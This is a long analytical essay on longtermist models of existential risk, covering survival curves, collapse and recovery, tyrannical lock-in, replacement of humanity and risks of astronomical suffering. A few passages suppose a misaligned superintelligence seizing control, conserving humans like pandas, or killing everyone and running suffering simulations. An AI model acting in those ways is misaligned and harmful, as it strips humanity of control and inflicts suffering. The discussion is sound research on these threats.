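Ord answered that he does want to take account of animals' wellbeing, but wasn't sure the curve is the right place for it. He intends the curve to measure only the value that humanity affects through its choices, not all the value in the universe. Once humanity is extinct, it no longer adds value by flourishing and has no more choices to make, so on many measures its contribution from then on is zero. Setting the curve to zero also makes the analysis much simpler. He added that this doesn't justify ignoring the effects of our actions on others, who could have their own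 place in the calculation.

Ord considered letting the curve show humanity's effect on the value of all beings' lives at each moment, but he thought it might not return to zero after extinction and might then differ between trajectories. Suppose the animals on Earth would have lives worth 5 in total if humanity vanished, and 2 if it survived and took more of their habitat. Including the animals, the good future is worth 102. Extinction from a human disease would leave 5, and an asteroid that also killed the animals would leave 0. Reducing the risk of the disease by one percentage point would gain 0.97 in expected value, and the same reduction for the asteroid would gain 1.02. Ord counts the two extinctions as the same loss because he sets the value after extinction at zero.

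The difference is small here because I assumed that animals' lives have little total value compared with humanity's future. Greaves gives this some support by arguing that human extinction would plausibly lower expected value by much more than the extinction of another species. But she compares humanity with only one species at a time. There are vastly more wild animals than people, and nobody knows whether their lives are good or bad on the whole. If they are bad, the animals' share of W is negative, and a humanity that spread wild nature to other planets might make things worse.

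The calculation can leave out value that would exist whatever humanity did. If the animals' lives were worth 5 with or without us, both totals would rise by 5 and the difference between them, which is what matters for a decision, wouldn't change. Ord can therefore safely set the value after extinction to zero to the extent that extinction changes no value other than humanity's own.

### If someone else takes humanity's place

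MacAskill raised a larger problem in the same exchange. If *Homo sapiens* died out, another species with advanced technology might evolve on Earth, and alien civilisations might settle the planets that humanity would otherwise have reached. MacAskill suggested that one could reasonably give each possibility a 90 percent chance, and suppose that either civilisation would be about as valuable as ours.

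If the two chances are independent, the probability that neither replacement appears is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value after extinction is then 99. Extinction therefore loses an expected 1 instead of 100, so raising humanity's chance of survival from 80 percent to 81 is worth 0.01 instead of 1. This assumes that either replacement would make up the whole loss and that having both would add nothing more.

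MacAskill offered the figures as an illustration, and the 1 percent depends heavily on each assumption. The two chances are probably not independent, because both depend on how easily intelligence evolves, which is unknown. In the extreme case, there is a 90 percent chance that it evolves easily and both replacements are certain to appear, and a 10 percent chance that it hardly ever evolves and neither appears. Each replacement still has a 90 percent chance, but 10 percent of the loss remains rather than 1 percent.

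Ord thinks humanity is more likely than not to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect, which puts the chance of aliens there below 50 percent. Even with a 90 percent chance of a later species on Earth, at least 5 percent of the loss would remain if the two chances were independent.

The value of the replacements matters most. If they were half as good as humanity, extinction would leave a value of 49.5, and about half of the loss would remain even if they were certain to appear. We have little evidence about what an alien civilisation would care about, so reasonable estimates of its value could range from zero to well above humanity's.

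A new technological species could take a hundred million years to evolve. On Ord's model of cosmic expansion, each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable stars out of reach, so a delay that long would lose only about 2 percent of them. The delay matters more if all civilisation stays on Earth, because it would use up a tenth of the billion years for which the planet remains habitable.

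Taking account of who might replace humanity can also change which catastrophe is worst. Extinction would leave the galaxy open to others. As MacAskill put it, if others would settle the galaxy anyway, preventing extinction changes how they and we use its resources, not whether anyone uses them. But a permanent regime that spread through the galaxy and produced nothing of value would keep everyone else out. On MacAskill's figures, reducing the probability of that regime by one percentage point is worth 1, a hundred times as much as the same reduction for extinction. A remnant of humanity confined to Earth wouldn't stop aliens from settling the galaxy, and that future would be worth at least 90 on the same figures.

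Ord replied that he doesn't mean the curve to include alien civilisations, or intelligent life that later evolves independently on Earth. His methods wouldn't work for all the value in the universe, since humanity can't plausibly speed up or protect all of it. But he also said that the curve should count humanity's effects on aliens and on whether another species evolves after us. Taking a planet that someone else would have settled is such an effect. So if replacements are likely, he has to either give extinction a positive value or subtract the value of the civilisations that humanity displaces from the value of humanity's survival.

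The second option amounts to the measure in *Beyond Existential Risk*, where value is the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. Extinction today then stays at zero by definition, and on MacAskill's figures a good human future is worth 1 instead of 100. Ord prefers to draw a separate trajectory for each option and then subtract one from the other, rather than build the comparison into the curve. This gives the same answer only if the trajectory for extinction includes the replacements.

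### Replacement by AI

AI systems that replace humanity are harder to classify, because they would be neither strangers nor clearly part of humanity. MacAskill asked whether "humanity" includes uploaded people, AI systems that share human aims, and AI systems that don't share them but still produce something of moral value. Ord said he wanted to include any worthy successors. He had in mind beings that can steer the future towards what matters and whose own lives are part of what matters, though he wasn't sure that his framework needed either condition.

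Whether a successor counts as human makes no difference to expected value. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a human future worth 100, a 10 percent chance that AI systems replace humanity and create a future worth 60, and a 10 percent chance that everything ends. The expected value is 80 + 6 = 86. Someone who regards the AI systems as humanity's successors will say that S(t) settles at 0.9, that the futures in which potential survives are worth about 95.6 on average, and that W is zero. Someone who doesn't will say that S(t) settles at 0.8 and that W averages 30. They report different chances of survival but agree on the expected value, as long as each counts the 60 exactly once.

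The value-based definition favours putting the 60 in the first integral, because a future that good keeps most of what humanity could have hoped for, even if no humans are alive. Humans could also survive in a future where W is close to zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes control, creates almost nothing of value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

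Setting W to zero for every AI takeover would also hide differences between them. MacAskill pointed out that people can still make the future better or worse even if they fail to align AI with human aims. A system that promotes something worthless is much less bad than one that promotes suffering, so work that makes the first more likely than the second could be valuable even if it does nothing to keep humanity in control.

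## How long a post-catastrophe state lasts

The residual value W is a single number that represents the value of everything after a catastrophe. It depends on how long the aftermath lasts and what follows it. Humanity is far better off if a tyranny gives way to a free society after a century than if it lasts until extinction. A single survival curve does not distinguish between these outcomes because it records only when the catastrophe struck.

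Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that civilisation collapses in year 100, and a 50 percent chance that the survivors of a collapse rebuild by year 1,000. The survival curve drops to 0.8 in year 100 and stays there, but the probability that civilisation exists rises from 0.8 to 0.9 by year 1,000. The formula with W can still give the right total, but when recovery is this likely, W has to account for a second civilisation, which can itself collapse and recover.

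### Following humanity from state to state

A model with four states makes all this easier to track. The states are potential intact, collapsed, locked in and extinct. The collapsed state includes collapses from which humanity may well recover, so entering it is not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

A transition rate is the hazard rate for moving from one particular state to another, meaning the chance per year that humanity makes that move, given that it is in the first state. The intact state has three transition rates, one to each of the other states, and they add up to the hazard h. Humanity can return to the intact state from the collapsed and locked-in states, but it cannot leave the extinct state.

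If the yearly rates of leaving a state are constant, the average stay is 1 divided by their sum, and the chance of each outcome is its rate divided by that sum. For example, if a collapsed civilisation has a 1 in 2,500 chance of recovering and a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out each year, the rates add up to 1 in 2,000. The collapse then lasts 2,000 years on average and has an 80 percent chance of ending in recovery.

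Let vᵢ be the value of a year in state i, qᵢ the total rate of leaving it, and pᵢⱼ the chance that humanity goes to state j next. The expected value of the future for a humanity in state i is

Vᵢ = vᵢ/qᵢ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼVⱼ.

The first term is the value of the present stay, and the second is the average value of whatever comes next.

### What duration and recovery are worth

Suppose a year in the intact state is worth 1 unit and carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. The intact state then lasts 1,000 years on average and is worth 1,000 units. Suppose also that the catastrophe leaves a state worth only 0.001 units a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year. That state lasts 100,000 years on average and adds 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units, for a total of 1,100. Although a year of the aftermath is worth only a thousandth of an intact year, the aftermath as a whole is worth a tenth of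 the intact period because it lasts a hundred times as long.

If the aftermath had a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, it would add 1,000, as much as the good period. The catastrophe would then cut the expected value of the future from 2,000 to 1,000, well short of Greaves's 90 percent threshold. So two collapses could leave remnants whose members live in exactly the same way, yet only one collapse might be an existential catastrophe, just because its remnant can expect to end sooner.

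Now let the aftermath be worth nothing, but let it return to the intact state half the time and end in extinction otherwise. The value of the future, V, is 1,000 for the first good period plus a one-half chance of starting again:

V = 1,000 + ½V,

which gives V = 2,000. Adding up the good periods one by one gives the same answer, since 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000. If each collapse lasts 1,000 years on average, humanity has a 5 percent chance of getting through its first 3,000 years without a catastrophe, but a 21 percent chance of being in the intact state at the end of them.

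The possibility of recovery doubles the value of the future here, but it doesn't change the value of preventing a collapse. Preventing one secures a future worth 2,000 instead of a 50 percent chance of that future, so the gain is 1,000, the same as when recovery was impossible. Preventing an immediate extinction is now worth 2,000. Making recovery more likely can be as good as making collapse rarer. Halving the yearly risk raises V to 4,000, and so does raising the chance of recovery after each collapse from 50 to 75 percent.

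The length of the collapse does not affect these figures, because the model counts the years of collapse as having no value and sets no final date. Length would matter if there were a deadline. For example, if civilisation can never leave the Earth, a collapse lasting half of the planet's remaining habitable years would remove about half of humanity's future, even if recovery were certain.

Constant rates also imply that a third recovery is as likely as a first. This may overstate the chance of later recoveries, since each civilisation uses up the coal, oil and metals that are easiest to reach. If the chance of recovery is ½ after the first collapse, ¼ after the second, and keeps halving, V falls from 2,000 to about 1,640.

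### How likely recovery is

Tangermann, in *Expert Says Collapse of Human Civilization Looks Like the Most Likely Scenario*, describes Luke Kemp's survey of more than 400 societies that collapsed over 5,000 years. Kemp concludes that "self-termination is most likely" for present civilisation too. But people went on building complex societies after all of these collapses, often with help from surviving neighbours, which would not exist after a global collapse.

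*How long until recovery after collapse?* uses work by the researchers Wand and Hoyer to gauge how long a recovery might take. They fitted growth curves to the histories of 23 regions and found that a region typically took about 2,500 years to get from early farming or herding to the complexity of a pre-industrial state. Survivors with books and ruins to learn from might be quicker. A delay of 2,500 years would be a quarter of one percent of a million-year future. At the natural extinction rate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, below 1 in 870,000 a year, it would add an extinction risk of less than 0.3 percent, though the risk would be higher for a small and scattered population.

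However, the 23 histories end before industrialization, the step that depleted fuels and ores would make harder. They also come from regions where complex societies developed, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that survivors would develop such societies.

A collapse can last a very long time and still be recoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end or cripple civilisation, therefore treats duration and recoverability separately. It also calls for any estimate of the chance of recovery after a collapse to be labelled as conditional on that collapse. If there is a 12 percent chance of collapse and half of all collapses are permanent, the chance of a permanent collapse is 6 percent today, but it would be 50 percent once a collapse had occurred. Mistaking the second figure for the first would overstate today's risk by a factor of about eight.

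After a collapse, humanity could go extinct, stagnate technologically indefinitely, or fall into a dystopia it can't recover from. Rodriguez studied whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction and treated the other two outcomes as separate questions. A low risk of direct extinction therefore doesn't imply a high chance of recovery, because survivors could stay at a pre-industrial level until a natural disaster killed them.

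*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years, in which civilisation can collapse and recover repeatedly. Depending on the scenario, civilisation is technologically active for between about 38 and 100 percent of its lifespan. Resource depletion generally drives the collapses, though outside hazards matter more in one scenario. The paper recommends decentralised power grids and communications so that more technology survives a collapse, but its sensitivity analysis leaves out the fraction of technology that survives because it has a negligible effect on every outcome. Either the recommendation is weaker than it sounds or the model makes rebuilding too easy. Also, 1,000 years is too short to distinguish a permanent collapse from a slow recovery.

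Human extinction might not end civilisation permanently, because another species or aliens could take humanity's place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates the chance of this at more than 50 percent for a new species, provided most other mammals survive, and around 50 percent for aliens. He suggests that such replacements might lower the value of preventing extinction by 75 percent. A model of states would therefore need a transition from human extinction to a non-human civilisation.

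### Two calculators

Two free calculators, designed for longtermists, let people enter their own transition probabilities and estimate how much an event changes the probability that humanity will eventually spread to other star systems. Their designer argues that asking whether an event is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's potential, reduces a question of degree to a yes-or-no answer.

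The simpler calculator runs on a web page. Civilisation starts in the time of perils. It can fall back to an industrial or pre-industrial state, rebuild to another time of perils, or settle a second planet. Every path finally ends in extinction or in an interstellar civilisation. The user supplies the chance of each move, and the calculator works out the chance of an interstellar future from every state. It then compares the loss from each change of state with the loss from extinction. An early set of estimates by the designer gave these results:

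| State | Chance of an interstellar future | Loss on entering it today, as a share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Present time of perils | 52% | 0 |
| Pre-industrial | 23% | 56% |
| Industrial | 27% | 48% |
| Later time of perils | 28% | 47% |
| Several planets settled | 78% | −50% (a gain) |

On these figures, a fall to a pre-industrial state isn't an existential catastrophe by Greaves's 90 percent threshold, but it does more than half as much damage as extinction. A funder who could cut either the risk of such a fall by two percentage points or the risk of extinction by one should cut the risk of the fall. Funding only work against extinction makes sense if smaller disasters are much harder to prevent or if civilisation almost always recovers from them.

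The full calculator, a Python program with about 65 required inputs, lets the chances change with circumstances. For example, recovery can become harder after each collapse, and extinction can become less likely as humanity settles more planets. The designer's pessimistic inputs give a 38 percent chance of an interstellar future and make a pre-industrial collapse 44 percent as bad as extinction. The optimistic inputs give 70 percent and 17 percent. David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global disasters, entered his own inputs and got 62 percent and 27 percent. The designer admits that the inputs are guesses, so the spread of results matters more than any single one.

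The calculators are seriously limited for studying lock-in because they treat every interstellar future as equally valuable. A tyranny that spread across the galaxy would count as complete success. The designer considers welfare important but outside the project's scope. The calculators are therefore most useful for studying collapse, where the main uncertainty is whether civilisation recovers.

### Why a lock-in might last

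For Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the danger of a lasting world tyranny. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's Reich fell in less than thirteen years, and both the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was a lucky accident. If it is inherently short-lived, he thinks it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk.

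Caplan's own answer is that a totalitarian regime's survival depends on succession, because it can outlive its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. A totalitarian state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, or it will fall dangerously behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no outside world. Caplan therefore considers the main dangers to be political movement towards world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession.

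Writing for Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. The historical record alone couldn't support that estimate. If totalitarian regimes fell at a constant rate after an average of 50 years, the chance of one lasting 1,000 years would be about 2 in a billion. Caplan's estimate depends on a world regime being different in kind from the ones that fell.

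80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports Caplan's 5 percent estimate as a risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and considers the true risk much lower. But Caplan's definition includes a regime that falls after 1,100 years and leaves a thriving civilisation. Although horrific for those who lived under it, such a regime would be a brief interruption in a million-year future. His 5 percent is therefore only an upper limit on his probability that a permanent regime will emerge in the period he considers.

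Advanced AI might give a world power the means to last that earlier dictators lacked. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes this case, and MacAskill summarises it in his essay. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant world power could write a constitution, give an AGI the goal of enforcing it, and put that AGI in control of the police and the army. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Whenever the enforcing systems had learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check whether the systems still had its goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

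The three researchers call a feature of the world locked in when an event greatly reduces the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. This is broader than defining lock-in as a state that is hard to leave. For example, centuries of change might follow a victory by either of two rival superpowers, but humanity's long-run future could be very different depending on which one won. To capture this, a model would need to replace its single "intact" state with a separate state for each winner, with different transition rates out of them.

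MacAskill adds other ways power could last. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies, and they might design subjects who sincerely support the regime. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them without ruling anyone else. He also points out that a regime can last because nobody with power wants to change it, so the rate of exit can be low even when exit is possible.

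A government can entrench itself in stages. It might secure itself for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each of these lengthening periods. After ten of them, or 10,230 years, it has a 35 percent chance of still being in power, whereas a regime with a constant 10 percent risk per decade would have almost none. The first regime will eventually fall, but its average lifespan is infinite. If its chance of falling also halves from one period to the next, starting at 10 percent, it has an 81 percent chance of never falling. Its cumulative risk is then finite, which is also the condition for humanity to have a chance of surviving for ever.

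### Why it might end

According to 80,000 Hours, war, resistance and failed successions have typically brought down totalitarian states. MacAskill argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies, its subjects could be designed not to rebel, and an immortal ruler would need no heir. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that permanence is possible, but not that history is slowing down. Removing the known causes of collapse also isn't enough. For a regime to last a million years on average, the combined probability of everything that could end it, including causes nobody has thought of, must be one in a million per year. A few thousand years of government can't provide enough evidence to establish a probability that low.

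The limited evidence about ageing points against escape velocity. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* finds that a group of civilisations dating from 3000 BCE to 1000 CE became more likely to end as they aged. However, all of them had mortal rulers, and none governed the world.

The "Big Brother" surveillance state in the technosphere simulation also collapses early and often, according to a finding quoted in Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* This is weak evidence against a durable tyranny, because each scenario's rate of resource depletion is an assumption of the model, and a regime that managed its resources carefully could last longer.

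The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He thinks MacAskill's book on the long-term future uses one name for two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, nobody rules, but long competition in a stable universe makes the "fittest" values dominant. A revolt or a change of heart might end a ruler's control, but it would do little against values that persist because they help their holders compete. Arguments about AI police and immortal dictators therefore apply mainly to the first process.

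MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, will shrink by about a third this century, leaving most of it to be resolved later. In making this estimate, he assumes a reasonable chance of AGI, followed by explosive technological progress, within the lifetimes of people now alive.

In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that dystopias must end eventually, but that humanity will then be much more likely to fall into collapse or extinction than to fulfil its potential. The designer of the calculators concludes that a "permanent" dystopia is a form of premature extinction, because most of the loss comes from humanity ending early. This conclusion is too strong if a fallen regime leaves survivors who can rebuild.

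Suppose that, in the four-state model, the intact state is again worth 1,000 and ends in collapse 50 percent of the time, in lock-in 20 percent and in extinction 30 percent. Collapse leads to recovery 80 percent of the time and to extinction otherwise. In line with Ord's view, a locked-in regime ends in extinction 60 percent of the time, in collapse 30 percent and in a direct return to the intact state 10 percent. If neither collapse nor lock-in has any value of its own, the future is worth about 1,880 starting from the intact state, 1,500 from collapse and 640 from lock-in.

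Lock-in therefore destroys about two-thirds as much value as extinction, even though nine regimes in ten end in ruin. Most of the remaining value comes from regimes that collapse and leave survivors who rebuild, so the survivors' chances of rebuilding matter more than the chance of a peaceful transition. If the regime never ended, lock-in would be exactly as bad as extinction. These results don't depend on how long the regime lasts before it falls, but only because years under it count as worth zero.

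## When the locked-in future is vastly negative

The last example counted the years under a locked-in regime as worth zero, but life under a cruel enough regime is worse than no life at all. Ord conceded in the 2023 exchange that such futures expose a limitation of his model, because the curve of value may "continue in very important ways" after the catastrophe. He was sure the model could be extended to cover them, and thought the hard part would be keeping the mathematics manageable.

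### No lower limit

The definition of existential catastrophe rules out a W far above zero but sets no lower limit. Greaves, for example, includes events nearly as bad as premature extinction "or worse", so W can be −100, −1,000 or lower.

Treating W as zero therefore causes a small error when W is slightly positive and a large one when W is very negative. If the good future is worth 100 and W is 10, moving one percentage point of probability from the catastrophe to the good future gains 0.9, and treating W as zero overstates that gain by a ninth. If W is −1,000, the same shift gains 11, and treating W as zero understates the gain by a factor of 11. The error grows without limit as W falls further.

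Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of a flourishing future worth 100, a 15 percent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 5 percent chance of a permanent tyranny worth W. The expected value of the future is

0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × W = 80 + 0.05W.

If the tyranny is as bad as the flourishing future is good, W is −100 and the expected value is 75. If it is ten times as bad, the expected value is 30. In both cases, existential risk is 20 percent and the survival curve of humanity's potential settles at 80 percent.

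Moving one percentage point from extinction to flourishing gains 1, whatever the tyranny is like. Moving it from tyranny to flourishing gains 2 if W is −100 and 11 if W is −1,000. But people who prevent an extinction don't usually get to choose what happens instead. If they deflect an asteroid, history continues, and it may still end in tyranny. Suppose the rescued percentage point splits between flourishing and tyranny in the same proportion as the existing chances, 80 to 5. The gain is then

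0.01 × (80 × 100 + 5 × W)/85.

| Value of the tyranny, W | Expected value of the future | Gain from moving one point from tyranny to flourishing | Gain from cutting extinction by one point, split 80 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 75 | 2 | 0.88 |
| −1,000 | 30 | 11 | 0.35 |
| −1,600 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| −3,000 | −70 | 31 | −0.82 |

A tyranny valued at −1,600 is 16 times as bad as flourishing is good, but flourishing is 16 times as likely, so the two cancel out. If the tyranny's value is below −1,600, preventing extinction does more harm than good on average.

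The possibility of a terrible tyranny can change whether another event counts as an existential catastrophe. An example is a collapse that would leave a future worth 5 and is so unlikely that it hardly affects the totals. If W is −100, the collapse would reduce expected value from 75 to 5. That loss of 70 passes Greaves's 90 percent test, which requires 67.5. If W is −1,000, expected value would fall only from 30 to 5, and the loss of 25 is below the required 27. The collapse would still leave a future worth 5, but that is now more than a tenth of the 30 that extinction would lose.

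### What the even split assumes

An 80-to-5 split assumes that humanity has the same prospects after being rescued from extinction as it would if it had never been in danger. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* warns that those prospects depend on which world is saved. Worlds that come close to nuclear war, for instance, may be more likely than others to have reckless or tyrannical governments.

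The assumption matters little when W is −100, because half of the rescued probability would have to go to tyranny before the gain disappeared. When W is −1,000, the gain disappears at 9.1 percent, and the even split already assigns 5.9 percent to tyranny. We can't estimate the chance of a permanent tyranny anywhere near accurately enough to distinguish 5.9 percent from 9.1 percent.

How humanity is saved also matters. Althaus and Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), suggest that disaster shelters might save humanity but lead to worse futures, because survivors could rebuild a civilisation with worse values and more dangerous arms races. They think making the world more stable plausibly improves both the chance of survival and the future that follows.

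Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, see such side effects as a reason for optimism, since many efforts to prevent extinction also promote peace and international coordination. Suppose a treaty cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point and also shifts a tenth of a percentage point of probability from tyranny to flourishing. With W at −1,000, that shift gains 1.1, three times as much as the reduction in extinction risk. If the treaty instead made tyranny more likely by the same amount, it would do more harm than good. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, analyses extinction and astronomical suffering together partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

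### A mild tyranny that lasts

W can be hugely negative even if no single year is very bad. A regime worth −0.1 a year that lasts an expected 100,000 years has a W of −10,000. A good period worth 1 a year for 1,000 years is worth only 1,000, so the regime's total harm is ten times the good period's total benefit.

Even with an expected duration of 100,000 years, the regime may be unlikely to last that long. For example, it could have a 99 percent chance of falling after a century and a 1 percent chance of lasting ten million years. Nearly all of the −10,000 would then come from the 1 percent chance, and past regimes provide little evidence about that case.

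In the four-state model, the length of a lock-in made no difference because its years were worth nothing. If each stay under the regime is instead worth −10,000 and nothing else changes, the value of the future from the intact state falls from about 1,880 to about −1,880. Halving the average stay to 50,000 years would raise it to zero. Making a tyranny easier to escape can therefore be very valuable, even if it doesn't prevent the tyranny or make a good future more likely after it falls.

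### Which results change sign

If the default future has a negative expected value, prolonging humanity's existence makes things worse unless it also changes the kind of future that follows. In Thorstad's simple model, cutting this century's risk of extinction by a fraction f is worth fv, which is a loss when v is negative. With a constant hazard rate h, the future is worth v/h, so halving h doubles the harm when v is negative.

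The value of reducing *existential* risk doesn't reverse in this way, as long as "existential" refers to lost value. Moving probability from a future worth W to a better one worth V gains V − W, which is positive even if both are below zero. Reducing extinction risk doesn't always have this effect, because the probability taken from extinction may go largely to tyranny.

Ord's enhancements, which multiply the value of every future year by the same factor, also become harmful when the future is negative. A factor of 1.0125 turns a future worth −100 into one worth −101.25. An improvement that adds a fixed amount of value to every year remains good, because it moves the whole curve up. If the end date is fixed, bringing progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's level with one at the final level. This is harmful if the final level is worse than today's, even when the future as a whole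 is good.

None of this is a good argument for hastening extinction. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* rejects that conclusion and recommends improving the quality of the future if humanity survives. An attempt to cause extinction would be monstrous to almost everyone alive, and it could easily produce a ruined or brutal world instead. Anyone unsure whether the future is good can work on preventing the worst outcomes, which improves expected value whether the future's total value is positive or negative.

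### Risks of astronomical suffering

Researchers who study very bad futures call the danger an s-risk, short for "suffering risk". Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, argued that settling space would probably increase total suffering. Since many people want humanity to spread through the cosmos anyway, he recommended prioritizing making such a future good if it happens over ensuring that it happens. Daniel (2017), in the introductory talk *S-risks*, called these "the worst existential risks".

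S-risks originally covered any suffering that vastly exceeded all the suffering on Earth so far. Lukas Gloor explained in a comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* that the Center on Long-Term Risk changed this definition because a galaxy-sized utopia whose inhabitants got occasional headaches could have qualified, and people might have thought the whole utopia ought to be prevented. The newer definition requires the suffering to be significant compared with the amount we should expect the future to contain.

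Some s-risks aren't existential risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The suffering would be astronomical, but there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so most people would say humanity had kept its potential. Greaves's sadist, whose victims leave no descendants, is another example if existential catastrophes have to be permanent.

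A painless extinction, by contrast, can be an existential catastrophe without being an s-risk. But an AI that had killed everyone might then run vast numbers of detailed simulations containing minds that suffer. In the three-outcome example, extinction is valued at 0 on the assumption that nothing like this happens.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are unintended results of pursuing some large goal, agential ones come from deliberate harm by powerful beings, and natural ones arise without anyone's involvement. Agential risks include a tyrant who enjoys cruelty and a threat to create suffering in order to extort concessions from a compassionate opponent. An economy that runs on suffering digital workers could be an incidental risk, because it doesn't require anyone to wish them harm.

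### How likely such futures are

In an introduction for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann calls the probability of astronomical suffering "not negligible". One argument for this is that it could come about in many ways. Ten independent routes, each with a 1 percent chance, would give a 9.6 percent chance that at least one led to disaster. Althaus and Gloor point out that people tend to underestimate combined probabilities of this kind. But the argument doesn't show that each route has a 1 percent chance, and it would be just as easy to list ten ways to create astronomical happiness.

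In their Center on Long-Term Risk article, Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if extreme suffering counts as about as bad as extreme happiness is good. But they reject a happiness-to-suffering ratio of a million to one, which some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them privately. In the three-outcome example with W at −100, a ratio that high would require the chance of tyranny to be below one in a million. Such confidence seems unjustified given how little anyone knows about the distant future.

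They compare this ratio with what they call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the exchange rate. In the example, the ratio is 80 to 5, or 16, so someone who weights suffering 16 times as heavily as happiness would be indifferent to extinction, in effect setting W at −1,600. Someone who weights them equally but expects the tyranny to contain 16 times as much suffering would also set W at −1,600. Readers can't tell from W alone whether people disagree about ethics or about what the future will be like.

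The average can also be misleading. Althaus and Gloor think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it. The expected value could then be positive even if the typical future were bad.

### The argument that the future will be good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz add up the welfare of all sentient beings and focus on futures in which humanity settles space, since those would contain by far the most beings. They first imagine today's world extended to other planets, where the result depends on how much small animals count. When they weight each being by its number of neurons, happy people outweigh suffering wild animals and the total is positive. The total becomes negative when they weight by the square root of that number, because an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons then counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth, and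 the animals' suffering dominates.

Their main argument is therefore about what powerful future beings will want. These beings' preferences could be parallel to the ones we would have after careful reflection (they value the same things), anti-parallel (they value exactly what we find bad), or orthogonal (each side is indifferent to what the other cares about). For example, someone who only wants to fill the galaxy with statues has preferences orthogonal to those of someone who cares only about welfare. Because there are so many possible things to want, values that drift away from ours are far more likely to become orthogonal than anti-parallel. So future beings will probably spend much more on creating what we value than on creating what we abhor.

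Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that indifference can still do enormous harm. Factory farming exists because people want meat, and the animals suffer although hardly anyone wants them to. Powerless digital minds could be harmed in the same way, and they could eventually outnumber the beings who control them. But minds designed to be happy should produce far more welfare for the same resources than minds designed for work, so using even a small share of resources to create happy minds might outweigh widespread harm from indifference.

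Whether the total is positive or negative depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose that out of every 100 units of resources, indifferent beings use 90, kind beings use 9 to create happiness, and cruel beings use 1 to create suffering. Indifferent beings carelessly cause 1 unit of suffering per unit of resources, while kind and cruel beings, who act deliberately, produce 100 units of happiness or suffering. The total is 900 − 100 − 90 = 710. If deliberate effort produces only 10 units per unit of resources, the total is 90 − 10 − 90 = −10. If it produces 100, but the suffering that cruel beings create matters ten times as much as the same amount of happiness, the total is 900 − 1,000 − 90 = −190.

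Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space looks good on most views that judge the future by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. It looks bad only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is little value in our descendants having the option to learn whether expansion is good and stop if it isn't, because the people most likely to create a terrible future are the least likely to choose against it. In a rough model where the future's value has a 90 percent chance of being between −0.9 and 0.9, they put the option's value at 0.07. The problem is especially clear under a permanent tyranny, where only the regime would still have the option.

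Like MacAskill, they consider who might replace humanity after extinction. In their example, Ana expects human settlement of space to be bad. If she thinks that aliens or an uncontrolled AI would do even worse, she should be more willing to oppose human extinction. Chris, who expects human settlement to be good, should become more worried about extinction if the replacements would be bad, and less worried if they would be good but not as good as humans.

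For Ana, preventing extinction is an improvement only if the replacements' future would be bad enough to make up for the chance that nobody replaces humanity. If the human future is worth −10 and replacements have a 50 percent chance of appearing, their future must be worth less than −20.

### Why critics aren't convinced

Critics who give special weight to suffering question whether the values that survive will be as benign as Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect. Cultures and species spread partly because their members want to survive and multiply. Even kind descendants might therefore create more life when creating less would be better, and many of those lives could be miserable. Careful reflection might not correct this bias if everyone reflecting has inherited it.

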